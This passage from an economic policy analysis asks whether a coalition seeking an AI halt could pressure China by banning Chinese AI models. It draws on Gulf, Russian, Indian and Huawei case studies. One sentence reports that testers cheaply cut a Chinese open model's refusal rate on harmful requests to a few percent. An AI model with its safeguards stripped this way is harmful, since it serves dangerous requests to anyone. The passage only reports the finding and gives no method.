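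The US government now controls the supply directly. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, a July 2026 rule published in the Federal Register, lets Emirati government agencies and two AI companies buy advanced chips without a licence. Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* names the companies as G42 and its subsidiary Core42. The companies' approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies or successfully apply to keep it. The government agencies, which include the armed forces, have no such deadline.

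Hancock reports that G42's executives have held early talks with American companies about selling a majority stake, and experts she cites connect the talks with access to chips after the deadline. G42 also wants to raise money, so chips may not be the only reason. Even so, G42 is considering giving up control of the whole company, whereas ByteDance resisted selling just the American part of TikTok for more than five years.

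The Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that American officials worried about G42's Chinese partners and equipment. The Emiratis learned what the US government wanted partly through an undercover CIA officer in Abu Dhabi. G42 then cut its exposure to China, replaced Chinese technology and accepted new security rules, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in April 2024.

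The United States offered G42 better technology in return for leaving China, so complying helped the company's AI ambitions. Under an AI halt, the UAE would have to give up some of those ambitions, and its government might then return to Chinese suppliers if they had chips to spare. The episode is good evidence that chip access can change a Gulf company's partners and ownership, but weaker evidence that it could stop an AI programme.

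Both countries have also invested heavily in American AI. Zawya's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund* reports that MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, raised $49 billion through an AI fund and aims for more than $100 billion in assets. MGX owns shares in OpenAI, and HUMAIN invested $3 billion in the American developer xAI early in 2026, more than Aramco's entire cash contribution to HUMAIN. A coalition could freeze such holdings, but this would frighten other foreign investors.

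Abu Dhabi's government is also a customer of American developers. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes four agreements that OpenAI signed there in November. Losing OpenAI's models would probably disrupt the emirate more than losing every coalition customer for its own models.

### Russia after 2022

Russia comes closest to a test of near-complete exclusion. After it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments cut off most of Russia's large banks, banned exports of advanced chips and drove many foreign companies to leave. The two main Russian developers of language models, Sber and Yandex, kept developing them.

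Sber is Russia's largest bank, and the state owns just over half of it. The United States put it under full blocking sanctions in April 2022, and its profit fell by more than three-quarters that year. It still launched its chatbot GigaChat in April 2023, and its profit recovered to a record of about 1.5 trillion roubles ($18 billion) the same year. Sber also uses AI to approve loans and run its branches, and estimated that AI was worth more than 350 billion roubles to it in 2023. The estimate is Sber's own and covers much more than language models, but it explains why a bank would pay for language models even without foreign customers.

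Yandex, Russia's main search company, funds its YandexGPT models with revenue from advertising, taxis and online shopping. Google stopped selling advertisements in Russia in March 2022, which sent some of its customers to Yandex. Yandex's revenue rose from 356 billion roubles in 2021 to about 1.1 trillion in 2024, far faster than inflation. Exclusion hurt Yandex more through its investors. When Nasdaq suspended trading in Yandex's shares, holders of $1.25 billion of its bonds gained the right to early repayment. Yandex did not have enough money available to repay them all, but it negotiated a settlement and survived.

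Lost AI sales can explain almost none of the damage to Russian AI. Sber and Yandex launched their chatbots a year or more after the sanctions, mainly for Russian users, so the chatbots had no Western customers to lose. Neither company publishes the share of its AI revenue that comes from coalition countries, but it must be close to zero.

Chips were a much greater loss. Yandex trained YaLM 100B, a language model it released in June 2022, on 800 Nvidia chips over 65 days. Nvidia had stopped selling to Russia that March, and Russian buyers have since had to import its chips through other countries, at higher prices and without Nvidia's support. Sber's chief executive, Herman Gref, said in 2023 that graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, were the hardest hardware to replace. Sber had plenty of roubles but could not buy chips in the large, regular deliveries that frontier training requires.

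Emigration also harmed Russian developers. Russia's digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, said in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists had left that year, but that most still worked for Russian companies. Yandex's founder, Arkady Volozh, left as well. In 2024 Yandex's Dutch parent company sold the Russian business to Russian investors for about $5 billion. The parent kept about 1,300 employees abroad, took the name Nebius and now rents AI computing power to Western customers, including Microsoft. The war and the fear of conscription drove much of this emigration, so a ban on AI sales alone would be unlikely to have the same effect.

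It is hard to say how much all this slowed Russia, because its developers were already behind before the sanctions. YaLM 100B came out two years after OpenAI's GPT-3, which was larger. In November 2025 Sber released the weights of a GigaChat model with 702 billion parameters, about eleven months after DeepSeek released V3, a model of similar size and design. Judged by these delays, Russia has not fallen further behind. The comparison is crude, though, because size is a poor measure of ability and V3 was itself behind the best American models.

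Chinese open-weight models have softened the effect of exclusion. Yandex trained YandexGPT 5 Pro starting from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and the Russian bank T-Bank also builds its models on Qwen. This saves them the most expensive part of development but leaves them dependent on what Chinese developers choose to release. By mid-2026 DeepSeek had moved on to V4 and Moonshot to Kimi K3, so a Russian model in the class of DeepSeek V3 was at least a generation behind the Chinese labs and further behind the American ones. There is no reliable independent measure of the whole gap in 2026.

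Russia is therefore good evidence that exclusion does not make a state-owned bank or a large domestic internet company give up language models. It is weaker evidence of how exclusion would affect a frontier programme, which costs far more and which Russia did not have.

### India

India's government funds AI mainly through the IndiaAI Mission, which it approved in March 2024 with a budget of about 104 billion rupees ($1.25 billion) over five years. DeepSeek raised more than twelve times as much in its second funding round. The largest part of the mission's budget subsidizes computing power, and by late 2025 the mission had arranged access to more than 38,000 chips, mostly from Nvidia.

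The best-known recipient is Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru whose investors include American venture capital firms. The mission gave it six months' use of 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips, with a subsidy of about 990 million rupees ($12 million). In February 2026 Sarvam presented two models, the larger with 105 billion parameters. BharatGen, a group of universities led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, received about 9.9 billion rupees ($112 million). Both concentrate on Indian languages and users, and neither publishes revenue by market.

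Two established companies in the IndiaAI Mission earn most of their revenue abroad. Fractal Analytics, which sells data analysis to large corporations, earns about two-thirds of its revenue in the United States. Tech Mahindra, an IT services company with revenue of about $6.3 billion in the year to March 2025, earns about half in the Americas and a quarter in Europe. Hardly any of this revenue comes from the models they built for the mission, so a ban on only those models would barely affect them. A ban on the whole company would be ruinous, and both would almost certainly drop their models to avoid one.

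This makes company-wide exclusion a stronger threat in India than in China. India exported about $224 billion of IT and related services in the year to March 2025, mostly to the United States and Europe, and its government would be unlikely to risk those exports for models well short of the frontier. India also depends on the coalition for chips, even when it buys from the Gulf. *India-UAE pact challenges dominance of American tech giants* (Ghosh, 2026) describes G42's agreement to install an AI supercomputer in India that runs on Cerebras chips.

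| Country | Main funder | Coalition revenue share | Main dependence on the coalition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UAE | Abu Dhabi's government and state funds | near zero at Presight, or perhaps 13% if Albania counts; no figure for G42, TII or MBZUAI | chips, cloud partners and investments in American AI |
| Saudi Arabia | PIF and Aramco | no figure for HUMAIN | chips and American tenants for its data centres |
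| Russia | Sber's banking profits and Yandex's domestic businesses | no figure; close to zero for AI | chips, which it now imports indirectly |
| India | IndiaAI Mission and private investors | about two-thirds at Fractal (United States alone) and up to three-quarters at Tech Mahindra, mostly from other services; no figure for Sarvam or BharatGen | chips, venture capital and customers for IT services |

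## How much revenue a ban could remove, and what it would cost the coalition

If the whole coalition had banned Chinese AI in mid-2026, Chinese developers would have lost perhaps $1.6–3.6 billion in yearly sales. The four specialist labs would account for $1–2 billion of this. The rest would come from ByteDance and Alibaba, assuming they earn between a tenth and a quarter of their combined $6.4 billion of AI revenue in coalition countries. These sums greatly understate how much Western companies use Chinese models, because many companies run the models themselves or pay an American company to host them. A ban on using the models could therefore cost the coalition's own companies more than it cost the developers. A narrower ban on paying the developers would remove nearly the same revenue at a much lower cost to the coalition.

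### From a free download to a paid service

Airbnb's customer support runs on customized versions of Alibaba's free Qwen models. One version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), an account of a congressional investigation. Airbnb pays only the American providers whose servers it uses, and the investigators found that it had not paid any Chinese developer. A ban would therefore take no revenue from Alibaba here, though Airbnb would have to move its support system to another model.

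Many companies buy ready-made access instead of customizing a model themselves. A hosting company downloads the developer's weights, runs them on its own chips and sells access through its own API. If it charges $1 per million tokens and spends 70 cents on computers and staff, it keeps 30 cents and the developer gets nothing. If the customer had bought from the developer at the same price, a gross margin of 25% would have left the developer 25 cents for research. The host has no training costs to recover, so it can often match or undercut the developer's price.

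Hosting is already a large business. Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs Chinese open-weight models for big corporate customers, has passed $1 billion in annualized revenue, according to an investor quoted in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Gain Ground Overseas as Open Source Challenges US Rivals* (2026). That is twice Rhodium's estimate for DeepSeek. Fireworks also hosts American models, but if half its revenue came from Chinese ones, it would earn as much from them as Rhodium estimates DeepSeek earns from all its customers.

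The labs accept this because free models make them known. Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted little interest, according to *Kimi's Tightrope*, an article in the Interconnected newsletter about Moonshot's newest licence. Hardly anyone in the United States had heard of the company until programmers began using its later, open models. Hosts also serve customers that a lab short of chips would have to turn away.

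### Why downloads and token counts do not measure revenue

Goujon and colleagues count about 2.2 billion downloads of Chinese developers' models in 2025 from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing model weights. That was 41% of all downloads, compared with 31%, or 1.6 billion, for American developers' models. Alibaba's Qwen models alone had more than 1.4 billion.

Downloads bring in no money and are a poor measure of use. A company can download a model once and serve millions of customers with it for years, while an automated test may download the same small model thousands of times. The count also excludes downloads made more than a year after a model's release, and it does not separate coalition users from Chinese ones.

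In the week of 3–9 August 2026, customers of OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to many companies' models, ran 34.25 trillion tokens through Chinese models and 9.17 trillion through American ones. These figures come from *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. By 11 October, Chinese models had led for 24 weeks in a row, Yicai Global reports.

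Global Times cites an estimate by the bank UBS that Chinese models typically cost 10–20% as much to use as non-Chinese ones. Customers on OpenRouter ran 3.7 times as many tokens on Chinese models, but if that price ratio held there, they spent only 37–75% as much on them. Some of that money went to independent hosts rather than the developers. OpenRouter's data probably also overstate the Chinese share of the whole market, since large buyers of American models often sign contracts directly with the developer or a cloud company.

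Global Times, citing the People's Daily, reports that Chinese models regularly account for over 30% of the tokens American companies use and once reached 46%. This figure has the same problem. The paper does not name the platform behind the data. Even if the figure is right for American business as a whole, Chinese models' share of spending would be much lower, and the share that reaches China would be lower still.

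### How developers are starting to collect

The licence for Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in July 2025, required only that very large commercial users display the model's name (Willison, 2026). K3's licence goes further by requiring large hosts to sign a separate agreement, and affiliates' revenue counts towards its $20 million threshold.

The licence for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* exempts many users from payment. Companies may run K3 internally for free. They may also build it into a product for end users, as long as customers don't get API-like control over the model. Marketplaces that only pass requests on to someone else's servers are also exempt. Harvey, an American legal AI company, has built its first in-house model on K3, according to *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses* (Chen, 2026). Harvey owes Moonshot nothing if it sells that model only inside its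 legal software and runs no hosting business.

Moonshot can still collect from many of these users indirectly. K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, so a company would need at least twelve of Nvidia's H200 chips just to hold them in memory. Most customers will use a host instead, and nearly every sizeable host is above the $20 million threshold.

The largest hosts are the cloud businesses of Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Moonshot wants a revenue share of up to 30% from them, which would be the first big deal of its kind between a Chinese AI company and a major American cloud company, according to *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon over Kimi K3*, a Reuters report of 26 August carried by The Jerusalem Post. The talks were then at an early stage, and the two sides still had to settle the split, access to data and a way for Moonshot to check how many tokens the clouds had sold.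 Moonshot had already signed similar agreements with some smaller cloud platforms. Alibaba was seeking revenue shares from major users of its new open model, and Z.ai also plans partnerships with cloud companies.

These deals would give the coalition more leverage. If the American clouds sold $1 billion of K3 access a year and paid Moonshot 30% of it, nearly all of that $300 million would be gross profit, because the clouds would pay for the servers. At a gross margin of 25%, Moonshot would need $1.2 billion of its own API sales to earn as much. Its current foreign sales bring in perhaps $90–130 million of gross profit in total.

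In the formula for direct loss, g would be close to 1 for this income, so the direct loss would be close to the upper bound. Moonshot also could not reduce the harm by using the freed servers for research, because the servers would belong to the cloud companies. But the deals might replace some of Moonshot's own API sales, so the $300 million might not all be additional income.

A contract also makes a ban easier to defend in court. The newsletter Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who argues that American courts might treat downloading an open model as an exempt transfer of information, which the government may not be able to forbid. A revenue-sharing agreement, however, is plainly a transaction, and the Commerce Department can block certain transactions with companies from countries it considers adversaries. A sanctions listing would make it illegal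 for Americans to do any business with Moonshot.

Few developers have much income of this kind yet. If a coalition waited until American clouds were paying them hundreds of millions of dollars a year, a ban would remove more revenue, but by then many more of the coalition's own companies would depend on the models.

### What American companies save

| Company | Chinese models | Use | What is known about the money |
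| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airbnb | Qwen | customer support | no payment to a Chinese developer |
| DoorDash | 25 model families | several systems | no payment to a Chinese developer |
| Anysphere, maker of Cursor | a Moonshot model | basis of its own coding model, Composer 2 | no figure |
| Coinbase | GLM-5.2 and Kimi 2.7 | default models for its engineers | total AI spending nearly halved |
| Lindy | DeepSeek | its AI assistant, previously on Claude | running costs up to 90% lower |
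| Harvey | Kimi K3 | legal work | lower costs, no figure |

Goujon and colleagues report the savings at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, and cite Lindy as their example of savings of up to 90%. The Coinbase figure overstates what Chinese models contributed, because the company took five measures at once. One was to use expensive models only for difficult planning and cheaper ones to carry out the plans. Companies that advertise their savings are probably also the ones that saved most.

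The UBS price comparison gives a rough ceiling on the cost of a ban. Suppose a ban removed $2.5 billion of Chinese sales, near the middle of the range. If the customers bought the same number of tokens from closed American models at five to ten times the price, they would pay $12.5–25 billion, or $10–22.5 billion more than before. At a gross margin of 25%, the Chinese developers would lose about $0.6 billion of gross profit.

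The real increase would be smaller. Customers would move simple tasks to cheap American models or drop tasks that were no longer worth the price, and a stronger model may need fewer tokens to finish a job. The newest Chinese models also have less of a price advantage. K3 launched at about $12 per million tokens, close to Anthropic's mid-priced models, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). But the calculation leaves out everyone who gets Chinese models from an American host or runs them in-house. A ban on use would raise their costs too and would hardly affect the developers.

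Most of the extra money customers paid would go to American developers, mainly OpenAI and Anthropic, so the coalition as a whole would lose less than its customers, but the customers would still object. The ban under discussion in July could "lock in dominance" by those two companies, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that American labs were lobbying against open models because they feared the competition. Krikorian has a personal interest, since he switched to K3 for much of his daily work within days of its launch, as AsiaOne's *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (2026) reports.

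A company that saves a lot by using Chinese models may still be able to replace them quickly. DoorDash told the congressional investigators that replacing a Chinese model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately. Its count of 25 model families includes any on which it had spent at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs, so it may have used some of them very little.

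The coalition would face other costs if China retaliated. American companies reportedly earn about $500 million a year selling training data to Chinese labs, according to Bot Mutiny. That is close to the gross profit the labs would lose from a ban. Goujon and colleagues also expect Beijing to respond to tighter controls by using its hold on raw materials, magnets and batteries. Many more coalition companies need these supplies than use Chinese AI.

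### Bans in force and under discussion

Western governments had so far acted mainly to protect their own systems and their citizens' data.

| Measure | Status by December 2026 | Chinese revenue affected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek ban on government devices in Texas, New York and other US states | since early 2025 | very little |
| Removal of DeepSeek from US Defense Department systems | law of December 2025 | very little |
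| Italian order against DeepSeek's app, over personal data | January 2025 | very little, since the app is free |
| Czech ban on DeepSeek in public administration | July 2025 | very little |
| General US ban on leading Chinese models | reported under consideration in July 2026 | sales to American customers |
| US trade blacklisting of Moonshot | threatened in July 2026 | payments from American clouds |
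| US ban in federal systems, contract work and high-risk infrastructure | proposed in November 2026 | little directly, perhaps more through contractors |

The launch of Moonshot's K3 model prompted discussion of a ban in July. Parts of the Trump administration had already tried to bring in de facto bans on foreign open models, Axios reported, and K3's success revived the effort. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he might put Moonshot on a trade blacklist. American officials accused the company of acquiring Nvidia chips illegally and of copying Anthropic's Fable model through distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's performance.

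The administration did not follow through. Within days its officials were trying to protect open AI development while staying tough on China, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the AI framework the White House presented that summer left out open models. Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had not put any developer on the Entity List over distillation and was relying on procurement bans, technical defences and competition from American models.

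On 20 November Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, who chair two congressional committees, published the results of the investigation into Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere. In the foreword, they compare Chinese models with the cheap Huawei and ZTE network equipment that Congress later set aside $5 billion to remove (House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China, 2026). They argue that models are harder to trace because anyone can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product. That is a fair point, but the comparison is weaker on replacement costs, because changing a model requires no physical work on radio masts and DoorDash could move most of its uses almost at once.

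Even these critics did not propose a general ban. The strictest of their twelve recommendations would bar Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with a narrow waiver process, according to Bot Mutiny. This could also reduce private sales of Moonshot's K3. Microsoft, Amazon and Google are all large federal contractors, and they might decide that selling the model to private customers was not worth the trouble of keeping it separate from government work.

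Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes admitting Chinese models on the same terms as American ones, provided they pass safety tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. This might be good policy, but it would put no pressure on Beijing to join a halt, because a lab could comply by changing its models, as it can under the EU's AI Act.

### Would the coalition carry out the threat?

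Nordhaus's climate club works only if members can penalize outsiders at relatively low cost to themselves. A general ban on Chinese models does not clearly meet that condition. The United States has strong security reasons for a ban, and the chairs' report adds another. Testers spent only about $4,400 to cut the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest open model on harmful requests from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. If the American government still hesitates to impose a ban, a Chinese developer could reasonably doubt that thirty or more governments would do so together.

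A coalition that had agreed to a halt, however, would already have told its own companies to stop building stronger models, at a time when OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined ARR of about $105 billion and were growing fast. Governments willing to give up that growth would probably accept an extra $10 billion or so in software costs. The events of 2026 are therefore only weak evidence about what such a coalition would do.

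The coalition could also choose a ban that costs its own companies less. If it outlawed payments to Chinese developers but let companies keep using models they had already downloaded, Airbnb could keep its Qwen assistant and Fireworks could keep hosting older models with free licences. Many customers of the developers' own APIs could switch to an American host and run the same model at a similar price. The developers would still lose their subscriptions, API sales and licence fees, which are nearly everything they earn in the coalition. *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026) notes that downloadable weights could make an outright ban almost impossible to enforce. Payments are much easier to police, though some would still reach the developers through resellers outside the coalition.

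A payments ban would prevent hosts from lawfully offering K3, whose licence requires an agreement with Moonshot, unless coalition governments ignored the licence. It would not address the security risks or protect coalition developers from cheap competition, and that protection is one of MIRI's reasons for a ban on services from outside countries. Chinese labs might also stop publishing their weights if they could no longer hope to earn anything from foreign users, leaving coalition companies with ageing models while the labs' newer ones improved.

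Allied governments may be harder to win over to a ban than the American government. A ban on use would push customers in Germany or Japan towards American models, and access to those can disappear quickly. In June, US export controls forced Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 for all users. According to Goujon and colleagues, this strengthened demands for AI that no foreign government can switch off. Open-weight models meet that demand, and in mid-2026 the best ones were Chinese.

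The usual reply is that American open-weight models could replace the banned ones. The chairs recommend a national effort to build them, and Congress advanced a bill in September to promote them (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). Two senior House Republicans also urged Trump to back low-cost American models (The Jerusalem Post, *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*). A host's costs depend on a model's size and design, not its nationality. An American model as good and as efficient as K3 would therefore be about as cheap to run, and the only remaining burden of a ban would be the one-time work of switching.

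American open models still trailed Chinese ones in the autumn. The best came tenth in the latest independent ranking that the committees had reviewed, behind six Chinese models. More funding could probably close the gap, but American developers have the same trouble earning revenue from a free model as Chinese developers do. Nvidia gets around this by publishing open models and profiting when people buy chips to run them. The government could also subsidize open models. A subsidy of $2 billion a year would be large for them, but only a fifth of the lowest estimate of the extra bills.

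A halt would make replacing Chinese models much harder, because the coalition would have to obey its own training limits. Goujon and colleagues estimate that K3 uses 50–100 billion of its parameters for each token. Even at the low end, training such a model would pass the 10^24-operation limit in MIRI's draft treaty after about 3.3 trillion tokens, slightly less text than TII used for Falcon 180B in 2023. The coalition would need to finish its replacement before the halt, or persuade a company to publish the weights of an existing closed model, which would put a powerful system beyond anyone's control. Chinese models could then keep improving while the replacement did not, so the ban would cost coalition companies more every year.

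Good American open models would also reduce the revenue a ban could remove. If they are as cheap and capable as Chinese ones, many customers will switch without a ban, leaving Chinese labs with fewer sales in the coalition to lose. The threat of a ban is therefore most believable when the coalition can easily do without Chinese models, but a ban would then remove the least revenue from their developers.

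A believable threat of a ban also needs a believable promise to lift it if China joins the halt. Governments that had banned Chinese models for security reasons would still have those reasons after China joined, and American companies that had gained customers from the ban would lobby to keep it. If Beijing expected the ban to stay whatever it did, it would have no commercial reason to give up its frontier programme.

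## What happened to companies that lost Western markets

Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, lost more foreign business after 2018 than any Chinese AI lab has to lose, yet by 2025 it was spending almost twice as much on research as in 2018. The Russian antivirus company Kaspersky and the Chinese camera maker Hikvision also grew after the United States restricted their sales. ZTE, a smaller rival of Huawei, gave in within eight weeks in 2018, but it had lost access to American components, which is input denial rather than market exclusion. These cases are fairly good evidence that a large company can keep its research going without Western customers. They are much weaker evidence about whether a coalition could secure a halt by promising to reopen its markets, because none of these companies received such an offer.

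### How exposed Huawei was

Huawei took in 721 billion yuan ($105 billion) in 2018 and spent 101.5 billion yuan on research, according to Xinhua's *Huawei Reports Robust 2018 Revenue, Profit Growth* (2019). China accounted for 52% of revenue, Europe, the Middle East and Africa (EMEA) for 28%, the rest of Asia-Pacific for 11% and elsewhere for 9%, according to CCS Insight's *A Good Year before a Difficult Year*. None of these regions matches the coalition. EMEA includes the Gulf, Africa and Russia, and most of the revenue from the Americas came from Latin America because large American phone companies had avoided Huawei's network equipment for years. If half of Huawei's foreign sales were in coalition countries, those countries accounted for about 24% of its revenue.

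That made Huawei a far better target than today's AI labs. At its reported 2020 gross margin of 37%, losing that 24% would have cost Huawei gross profit equal to 63% of its research budget. If MiniMax lost every overseas customer, the lost gross profit would equal about 4% of its research budget.

The figures below for 2020 to 2023 come from Huawei's *Annual Report 2021* and *Annual Report 2023* (2024). Amounts are in billions of yuan. Huawei has moved some revenue between regions since 2019, so regional comparisons with earlier years are approximate.

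| Year | Revenue | China's share | Revenue outside China | Net profit | Research spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 721 | 52% | 349 | 59 | 102 |
| 2019 | 859 | 59% | 352 | 63 | 132 |
| 2020 | 891 | 67% | 293 | 65 | 142 |
| 2021 | 637 | 65% | 224 | 114 | 143 |
| 2022 | 642 | 63% | 238 | 36 | 161 |
| 2023 | 704 | 67% | 233 | 87 | 165 |
| 2024 | 862 | 71% | 247 | 63 | 180 |
| 2025 | 881 | 70% | 265 | 68 | 192 |
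| First half of 2026 | 468 | – | – | 24 | about 117 |

### Lost customers and lost chips

In May 2019 the US government put Huawei on its Entity List, so suppliers of American technology needed a licence to sell to it. Huawei first lost Google's apps, which Google stopped providing for its new phones. Few Europeans wanted a phone without Google's app store or maps, but the loss made little difference to buyers in China, which already blocked most of Google's services.

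Huawei could still get advanced chips until September 2020. The change in its sales between 2018 and 2020 therefore roughly measures what it lost through the missing apps and the first Western bans on its network equipment. Sales in EMEA fell 12% from the 2018 figure given by Converge Digest, and sales in the Americas fell 17%. The pandemic probably accounts for some of the decline. Revenue outside China fell by about 56 billion yuan, while revenue in China rose by 226 billion.

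Much of that Chinese growth would have happened without the sanctions. Huawei's sales in China had grown 19% in 2018, and two more years at that rate would have taken them to about 528 billion yuan, but they reached 598 billion. On this crude baseline, Chinese customers bought an extra 70 billion yuan of Huawei's products, more than the whole foreign loss.

Huawei's situation got much worse when it ran out of chips. In May 2020 the United States extended its controls to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American technology. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made Huawei's best processors, then stopped taking new orders from it and ended deliveries in mid-September. In August the United States widened the rule, mainly to stop Huawei from buying other companies' chips instead. Huawei's revenue fell by 255 billion yuan in 2021. It fell 31% in China, more than in any other region,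 although Beijing had not barred anyone from buying Huawei's products. The consumer business, mostly phones, accounted for 94% of the decline. The carrier business, which sells the network equipment that Western governments were banning, shrank by only 7%.

Part of the fall in Huawei's consumer revenue came from selling Honor, its cheaper phone brand, in November 2020 so that Honor could buy chips again under new owners. Honor had been selling more than 70 million phones a year, and Huawei shipped about 240 million in total in 2019. Since Honor's phones were cheaper than average, the brand probably brought in less than 30% of consumer revenue, or under 145 billion yuan. Its sale therefore explains at most about three-fifths of the 240 billion yuan fall in 2021. Most of the rest must have come from phones that Huawei could no longer make.

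Huawei's 2021 profit is misleading for the same reason. It includes a 57 billion yuan gain from selling subsidiaries and businesses, of which Honor was probably the largest. Without that gain, profit would have been lower than in 2020.

Huawei's sales recovered once it could obtain chips. In 2023 it returned to the market for expensive phones with the Mate 60, whose advanced Chinese-made processor surprised American officials (Fortune, 2025). Its revenue in China rose by 30.5% the following year, according to DIGITIMES. Western governments had not relaxed their bans, so the recovery is further evidence that the chip shortage had caused most of the earlier fall in sales.

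In 2025, Huawei's foreign sales were still 84 billion yuan ($12 billion), or 24%, below their 2018 level. At a 37% margin, that is about 31 billion yuan of lost gross profit a year, equal to 16% of what Huawei spent on research in 2025. The true cost is larger, because foreign sales would probably have grown without the restrictions. But this estimate also includes losses from the continuing lack of Google's apps and the best chips, so a ban on sales alone would have cost less.

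### Why research spending kept rising

When revenue fell by 29% in 2021, Huawei increased its research spending slightly. In 2022 it raised that spending by another 19 billion yuan. The lost revenue came out of net profit, which fell to 36 billion yuan that year. Huawei is owned by its employees and has no stock market investors to demand cuts. It also held 416 billion yuan in cash and short-term investments at the end of 2021, enough for almost three years of research.

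Huawei also borrowed heavily. Its total debt rose from 70 billion yuan in 2018 to 308 billion in 2023. By then it owed 191 billion on yuan bank loans at interest rates of no more than 4%, and four-fifths of that was not due for more than five years. Few companies under American sanctions could borrow so cheaply for so long, but Huawei could because it had access to a large domestic banking system.

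The restrictions probably slowed Huawei's research. Its research spending grew by about 18% a year from 2018 to 2020 but only 6% a year from 2020 to 2025. Huawei also had to spend some of that money on replacing parts and software it used to buy, such as Android. That work took engineers away from new products, so research probably slowed more than the spending figures suggest.

Huawei's latest accounts show the same preference for research over profit. Revenue rose 9.6% in the first half of 2026, but net profit fell 36% because of higher component costs and research spending, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Huawei H1 profit drop quickens to 36 per cent on rising costs* (2026). UDLAP's *Huawei, with an eye on self-reliance, ploughs 25% of revenue into R&D* reports that the business used 39.9 billion yuan of cash in those six months, after generating 31.2 billion a year earlier. Huawei could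 not sustain this indefinitely, but it could continue at that rate for almost six years if it still has about as much cash as it had at the end of 2023.

### What the Chinese state and Chinese customers replaced

Direct subsidies covered little of Huawei's research spending. The company recorded 2.6 billion yuan of government grants in 2021, less than 2% of what it spent on research. IEEE ComSoc's *Despite U.S. sanctions, Huawei has come “roaring back”* (2024), a summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports grants of nearly $3 billion over five years, or 3% of research spending. But annual grants exceeded $1 billion in 2023, more than four times the 2019 figure.

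Government orders were probably worth more. The investigation found more than 300 public contracts in 2023, worth about $5 billion, that specified equipment with Huawei's Kunpeng processors. That equals about 7.5% of Huawei's revenue in China, but much of the money must have gone to other companies. In 2021 Huawei's partners built over 80% of the products that used its Kunpeng and Ascend chips, and Huawei earned only part of the price.

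China's state-owned phone companies largely stopped buying from Ericsson and Nokia, sometimes even when one of them offered a lower price. The two had held about 15% of China's mobile network market before 5G. Huawei and ZTE gained sales at home as a result, just as Western governments were shutting them out. Goujon and colleagues count this protected home market among China's main structural advantages, because steady demand lets companies lower their costs and pay for research.

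The state also helped with the chip shortage. A company majority-owned by Shenzhen, Huawei's home city, bought Honor for several billion dollars, and a city investment group founded in 2019 funded chip factories and their suppliers. This support mattered more than the grants because Huawei had plenty of Chinese customers but too few chips to serve them.

Huawei's recovery came mostly from ordinary Chinese demand. Its annual revenue in China rose by 203 billion yuan between 2021 and 2025, while grants were only about 7 billion yuan in 2023. An AI lab shut out of the West could expect similar help, mainly from companies and public bodies that prefer a domestic supplier.

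### Whether Huawei changed its conduct

American prosecutors accused Huawei of evading sanctions on Iran and stealing trade secrets, and Western governments feared that Beijing could use Huawei's equipment to spy. Huawei denied wrongdoing and fought the charges in court. It could have settled the charges, but no concession would have removed the fear of spying, because Huawei is a Chinese company and must obey the Chinese government.

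The pressure seems to have moved Huawei closer to the Chinese government. By 2024 it was leading a state-funded project to develop memory for AI chips, and one of its researchers joked that they were becoming more like a state-owned company. A Huawei executive said that year that nearly half of China's large language models had been trained on its chips. The company had an interest in exaggerating that figure, but it has clearly become a major supplier to the Chinese AI industry. The restrictions were meant to weaken Huawei, but they gave it a strong reason to build products that now make chip controls on other Chinese companies less effective.

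### Kaspersky and Hikvision

| Company | Restriction | Revenue share at stake | Revenue | Research spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kaspersky | US sales ban, from July 2024 | no US figure | $822m (2024), $836m (2025) | no figure |
| Hikvision | US government purchases from 2019, new models from 2022 | 28% from all foreign markets (2018) | 49.8bn yuan (2018), 92.5bn (2024) | 4.5bn yuan (2018), 11.9bn (2024) |
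| ZTE | loss of American components, April–July 2018 | 43% from all foreign markets (2017) | 108.8bn yuan (2017), 85.5bn (2018), 90.7bn (2019) | 13.0bn yuan (2017), 10.9bn (2018), 12.5bn (2019) |

In June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned Kaspersky's software because it believed Moscow could use the company to spy on Americans. Kaspersky denied that it was a threat (Fortune, *Cybersecurity firm Kaspersky denies that it is a security threat*, 2024), then closed its American business. The company says its worldwide sales still rose 11% that year to a record.

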